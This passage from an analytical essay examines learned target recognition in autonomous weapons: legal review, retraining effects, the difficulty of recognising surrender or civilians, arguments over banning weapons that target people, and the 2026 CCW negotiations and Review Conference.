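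An army could get the benefit by adding learned recognition to a trigger it already uses, so that the weapon fires only when the trigger is activated and the network recognises a target. Even if fog made the network useless, the weapon would attack no more buses than before, provided the army kept using it in the same places. It would, however, miss more targets. The danger, as with the exclusion profiles that Moyes criticised, is that a commander relies on the extra check to justify using the weapon on a bus route.

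An old fuze is also a low standard against which to judge learned recognition. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so the relevant alternative may be a drone whose pilot can see the road. The case for learned recognition is stronger when jamming rules out such a drone, but even perfect recognition would not settle the target's legal status.

### What a legal review would need

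A legal review of a learned recogniser has to begin with the setting in which the army expects to use it. Besides the intended targets, such as armoured vehicles, reviewers need to know the terrain, seasons, sensor, distances and viewing angles that the training and test data covered. They should approve the recogniser only for the conditions in which it was tested.

Some of these limits are easy to enforce. Shaya found that accuracy fell steadily as the viewing angle moved away from those in the training data, from an average of 57% at a gap of 15 degrees to 26% at 45 degrees. Since a radar's operators always know its angle, Shaya suggests calculating the gap and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. If no analyst is available, the weapon could be set not to fire. Changes of terrain or camouflage are harder to quantify, so commanders would have to judge whether a place resembles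 the test sites.

Reviewers should then ask for separate error rates for buses, farm lorries, ambulances and other likely false targets, because an average can hide a high rate for one of them. None of the headline scores above gives these rates, and Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare accuracy with the rate of false alarms. Reviewers could also ask for the results of Shaya's checks with the background or the vehicle removed, which take only two extra training runs. A high score without the vehicle would show that the model could identify the target from the test site in the background.

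Retraining is harder to control than additions to a radar library. A rule about what the training data may contain is not enough, because new examples of one vehicle can change how the network labels another. In one of Shaya's experiments, a network trained only on low-angle images correctly labelled 22% of images taken from a much steeper angle. Shaya then gave it steep-angle images of 30 of the 40 types, while keeping the number of images per type the same. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9%. The network, which could not label an image "unknown", assigned about 90% of the images of those ten types to one of the other 30.

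The European tests found a similar effect. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial video from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered its score on ground-level video from 29.7 to 21.9. An army that updated its recogniser to find newly camouflaged tanks could likewise make it worse at ignoring lorries without meaning to.

Each retrained version is therefore a modified weapon, and reviewers need new evidence about it. A full review after every small update would be impractical when software changes constantly during a war. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests on the most important false targets after every update, and to hold a new legal review if the results worsen or if the army wants to use the weapon against new targets or in new places. Some of the test images would have to be new each time, because developers who consult the same images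 repeatedly tend to fit the network to them. Shaya used each test set only once for this reason.

US Directive 3000.09 requires a system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. It sets no maximum error rate for false targets. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat the directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon as the most cited. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges them to review their new drones, but neither appears to have published such a review.

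Even a thorough review can cover only the conditions the reviewers thought of, so armies also need to monitor the weapon in use. They would have to record what the sensor detected, which label and score the network assigned, and what investigators later found at the site, including for flights on which the weapon did not attack. A weapon that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not already transmitted. Armies most want drones to select their own targets where jamming prevents transmission, so they will learn least about those flights.

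## Weapons that recognise people, and the proposed treaty limits

Most published tests of learned recognition involve vehicles, which are easier than people both legally and technically. A tank is a military objective by nature, so reliably recognising one mostly settles whether an army may attack it. The same is not true of any class of people. Soldiers come closest, but a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected at that moment, while still having the same uniform, outline and body heat.

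### What a sensor would have to detect

According to Maya Brehm's 2019 policy note for Article 36 on targeting people, members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, like soldiers, if they have a continuous combat function. A uniform is good evidence that someone belongs to an army, but whether someone has a continuous combat function, is taking a direct part in hostilities or is hors de combat depends on conduct and context. Lawyers still disagree about where some of the boundaries lie.

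Suppose an army trains a loitering munition to recognise adults carrying rifles and sends it to search a district unsupervised. It finds a fighter climbing out of a trench with raised hands and a rifle slung across the back. The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but there is no standard signal. People raise their hands, wave a cloth, drop their weapons or shout, sometimes from behind a wall. Software trained to recognise raised hands would still miss the other signals. A fighter may also drop the rifle to surrender after the munition has chosen its target, for example during the ten seconds it would take to fly the last 300 metres at 30 metres per second.

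It is unlawful to attack a soldier whose wounds have left them defenceless, but a soldier with a broken leg who keeps firing remains a lawful target. If a weapon's software detects a soldier lying still beside a weapon, it would have to judge whether that person can still fight. Stillness and body heat are not enough to determine this, because a sniper also lies still and an unconscious person stays warm.

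Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through an act that is likely to cause a certain level of harm, causes that harm directly, and supports one side against the other. An armed civilian guarding a grain store who shoots at looters does not meet the last condition and remains protected, but one who shoots at enemy troops to hold the store for the army meets all three while the shooting lasts. The two guards could look identical to a camera. The advocacy group Article 36 concludes that detecting a firearm would not make someone a valid target, even in combination with clothing, gestures, height and location.

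A weapon that identifies people by shape could mistake a crutch for a rifle, since both are long, thin and often held close to the body. A wheelchair changes a person's whole outline. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, cites a 2021 report by Gerard Quinn, then the UN special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. Quinn questioned whether a weapon could determine "whether an assistive device qualifies a person with disabilities as a threat". A disabled person may also be unable to raise both hands or lie down quickly, so software that looks for standard gestures of surrender could fail to recognise that they are surrendering.

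A recognition system that mistakes a crutch for a rifle has misidentified an object, and training it on more pictures of people on crutches should make that error rarer. More pictures would help much less in deciding whether an armed guard is a civilian, because the image may not show why the guard is armed. A human operator watching the same video might not know either, but can wait, ask someone or consult an intelligence report, and must treat the guard as a civilian if in doubt.

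### Do the errors fall evenly?

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of the civilians in a town use crutches, and a recogniser mistakes 30% of them for fighters but only 0.4% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4%, or about 1%. A random test sample of 3,000 civilians would include about 60 people on crutches. Even if the recogniser classified all 60 correctly, its true error rate for that group could still plausibly be almost 5%, by the earlier formula. Recognisers also usually learn from peacetime pictures, in which people on crutches are rarer than they are in many wars.

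The best-known measurements of such gaps come from civilian software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a facial photograph. The error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The results show that a product can work well on average and badly for one group. These figures do not indicate how large any gap would be in a weapon, whose sensors would usually capture whole bodies from a distance, often in infrared.

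In these sources, the case against weapons that target people rests more on argument than on measurement. Neither Article 36 nor Automated Decision Research gives an error rate for any military system. The closest Article 36's note comes to military evidence is its discussion of "signature strikes", American drone attacks on groups of men whose identities were unknown but whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. Critics said that the patterns did not match the legal categories, that the evidence about the men was too thin, and that civilian men of military age lost protection because of their sex and age. Because people reviewed each strike, the example cannot show how often a machine would err, but it does show how a biased category can enter a target profile before anyone writes software. If the people labelling the training images count every young man near a checkpoint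 as a fighter, the network will learn to do the same.

The law already prohibits adverse distinction, the worse treatment of protected people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Article 36 argues that a state could hardly justify a difference in treatment that nobody can explain, particularly if secrecy prevents outsiders from examining the software. The draft elements in the CCW talks would have states take measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS does not specify which groups to test or how large a gap would be too large.

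### Two reasons for a ban

The ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 all want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. They rely on two premises that are easy to confuse, though one could be false and the other true.

The legal premise is that matching a target profile does not establish that a person may lawfully be attacked. An attacker may strike people only because of their status or conduct. Sensors detect proxies for these, such as outline, movement and clothing, which match status and conduct poorly and go out of date within seconds. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian, so a weapon that relies on the proxies alone will attack people whom its user had no right to attack. This conclusion could change, because it depends on sensors, software and the places where armies fight.

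The dignity objection holds that such a killing would be wrong even if the software never made a mistake. Automated Decision Research uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and then using that data to act against them. Article 36 breaks the objection into several parts. Someone must have a reason to kill that particular person, and a profile written months earlier does not supply one. Someone must also be able to explain afterwards why that person died. Finally, attackers are free to spare a lawful target, as a commander might on seeing a frightened teenage conscript, but a munition that strikes everyone who matches its profile removes that choice.

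Artillery is a problem for the dignity premise. A gunner who shells a trench may kill a dozen soldiers without seeing any of them or considering whether to spare one, and few people think this violates their dignity in a way that rifle fire would not. Supporters can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench at that moment. This is a real difference, but it concerns when and where the decision is made more than respect for the individual. The legal premise is better supported and is enough to rule out most uses armies would want. The dignity premise matters mainly if machines become very accurate, because supporters of a ban would then have to rely on it.

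### Replies to the ban

Commanders want weapons that could protect a camp at night, when tired sentries miss things and an attacker may be seconds away. Turkey wanted room for weapons of this kind, and said in a statement recorded in a September 2026 United Nations transcript that the text under discussion did not preclude autonomous functions for self-protection within limits that a person had authorised. Force protection is a good reason to use sensors that wake the sentries and guns that aim themselves, but a weaker reason to let a gun fire without a sentry's approval, because people walk up to military camps for many purposes, including to surrender. The case for automatic fire is stronger when a missile is approaching a ship, because the crew has less time to respond and the missile has no innocent explanation.

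Other defenders of such weapons point to places without civilians, such as deserts and sealed borders, where the chance of killing one may be close to zero, as it can be behind a guarded minefield fence. Article 36 objects that such zones shift the burden of proof, because anyone found inside has to show that they are not a target, when the law requires the attacker to show that they are. A careful army could partly meet this objection by keeping the zone small and guarding its edges, but the objection about surrender would remain, since people are most likely to become hors de combat in an area that contains only soldiers.

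The most ambitious reply is that machines may one day make better decisions than frightened soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against coded legal rules and block any that broke them. A machine has no life to lose, so it could hold fire until it was clear whether a person was armed. Russia has made a general version of this claim, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

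Article 36 dismisses such proposals as "imaginary techno-fixes" and denies that applying law is the same as computing a result. It dismisses them too quickly, because software that interprets video has improved fast, and a machine might come to recognise surrender as reliably as a person looking at the same pictures. But the machine should be compared with someone operating an armed drone from a safe distance, not with a frightened soldier. The drone operator is not in danger either, can also wait, and can use information that never reaches the drone's camera. The argument for the machine is strongest where jamming cuts the operator off. Even there, an army would need to establish that the machine handles surrendering and wounded soldiers well in those conditions, which would be hard to test because enemy soldiers are unlikely to take part.

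A ban on targeting people would also leave many people unprotected. Article 36 and the ICRC both point out that weapons aimed at objects kill the people inside and beside them. Even if a treaty prohibited every target profile of a human being, a bus on a mined road would still be at risk. Article 36 therefore calls the ban necessary but insufficient.

### Banning a trigger or setting conditions

Governments have two precedents for turning these arguments into a treaty. The Ottawa Convention bans mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, while the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets states keep sensor-fuzed weapons that meet technical conditions.

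Article 36 cites further precedents for rules that depend on whether a weapon is used against people. States have banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and customary law restricts the use of incendiary weapons against people. States agreed the laser ban, a 1995 CCW protocol, before any army had used the weapons.

Most current proposals combine the two models. The table includes the elements that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 and an American proposal from November 2026, both described below.

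| Proposal | Trigger that it would ban | Conditions on other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Systems designed or used to target people directly | Only military objectives by nature, with limits on area, duration, situation and number of strikes |
| Automated Decision Research | Systems that use sensors to target people directly | Meaningful human control |
| German army paper of 2019 | Lethal systems meant primarily for use against people | None, since it treats the ban as sufficient |
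| Expert group's elements | None | Human command, limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible |
| United States | None | Non-binding measures |

The ICRC (2026) repeated both of its proposals in August, in a working paper for the group's last session. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict. That rule concerns performance and follows neither precedent closely. Automated Decision Research reports that in 2023 Austria and Palestine proposed bans on targeting people. The German paper, as Article 36 describes it, would exclude systems meant primarily for use against objects. Including the word "primarily" would reopen the loophole that the Ottawa drafters closed.

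A ban on a trigger was easy to verify for mines because an inspector can see a tripwire. It would be harder to verify for a drone with a camera, because a software change can switch the same hardware from attacking only tanks to attacking people. An inspector would need access to the list of categories that the software may attack, which is still a much smaller demand than a reliable error rate. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" also covers an army that uses an anti-vehicle system against people without altering it.

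Drafters of the ban would have to decide what counts as targeting a person. A munition might attack rifles, motorcycles or hand-held radios, and its owner could say that it targets objects. The same problem arose with anti-vehicle mines that a pedestrian could set off by breaking a tripwire. Unless the ban also covers objects that people carry or ride, a government could keep much of the capability by describing the targets as objects.

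Anyone with a scale and a parts list can check most of the conditions in the cluster munitions treaty, which is an advantage over the conditions in the current talks. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether an army has exercised "context-appropriate human judgement", a phrase from the December 2025 draft. If states choose conditions instead of a ban, those conditions should include error rates for specified false targets, such as people who are surrendering or wounded.

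### The text agreed in September 2026

The expert group spent three years on a rolling text, a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The number of states that wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty grew from more than 40 at the start of the March 2026 session to more than 70 by the end of the week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September.

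The December 2025 draft lists three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target), while the American definition includes only selecting and engaging. Adding "identifying" could make it easier to argue that a simple mine falls outside the draft's definition, since a pressure plate arguably identifies nothing, but the draft does not settle the point. It covers weapons that only injure people or damage objects as well as those that kill.

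By September states had added an exclusion, so that the description does not apply when the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific targets and the timing, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Before the adoption, the chair explained for the record how the group understood this passage. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group rejected proposals to base it on the system's designed purpose or main function. States had argued over the same choice of words for anti-vehicle mines, and this time the group chose the broader wording. The chair also explained that a weapon does not come within the description just because people choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they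 have identified. The description does cover a weapon if people choose only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack.

On this reading, a Harpy searching for any hostile radar is a lethal autonomous weapon system, but a shell fired at six tanks that the gunners can see on video is not. The description works less well when the targets are people. Suppose an officer watches a platoon in a trench and launches a munition that picks out individual soldiers by itself. The munition seems to fall outside the description, because the officer has chosen a specific group and the moment of attack. Yet a soldier, unlike a tank, may raise both hands in surrender while the munition is in the air. The general law still protects that soldier, but new rules based on this description might not apply.

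The elements are mostly general. According to 日本時事新聞, they call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and a means of deactivating the weapon where feasible. Under the elements, responsibility also cannot pass to a machine. None of this prohibits targeting people. The December draft came closest to doing so, with a line that states should restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out targeting soldiers, although the stated aim was to reduce harm to civilians.

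Some stricter passages were dropped during the negotiations. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that they could not use lawfully. The United Nations transcript of the last week of talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that the chair deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. Some participants had complained earlier that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The ICRC says that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text.

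Governments also disagreed about whether the elements they had agreed to should lead to a treaty. Turkey said that the elements created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria said they fell well below its expectations and blamed late changes by a few delegations, but it wanted to use them to start negotiating a treaty at once.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

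The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any of the 128 parties could block a mandate to negotiate.

In September, Russia had said that existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States argued in a paper of 4 November for a non-binding instrument, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

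On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not commit its supporters to a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of states supporting a binding instrument at 98 midway through the conference, though Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a protocol within a year.

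| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal nature is left open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

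Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the final night of talks. Russia had blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the proposal's main terms were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. On Friday the draft referred first to a "framework protocol", then to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither phrase was in the text.

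Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The final document does not help to check Løvold's account, because it records that the conference failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, but not who objected. Jurist and CNA also attribute the weaker outcome to American and Russian opposition, so the broad account is probably right, though some details may be wrong.

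The mandate lets the expert group "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that explains how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The previous mandate was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the move from elements to a full text a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

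Supporters can still propose a ban on targeting people in the new talks, but any party can block it. States that would not accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a mandate are unlikely to accept a prohibition two years later. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after the CCW failed to ban them.

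India, South Korea and South Africa have warned against splitting the work between forums, and the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) argues that a treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours. The Ottawa Convention gives some support to both sides of the debate over a treaty without the major powers. Its parties destroyed tens of millions of mines although Russia, China and the United States never joined, but five parties later left because Russia had stayed outside.
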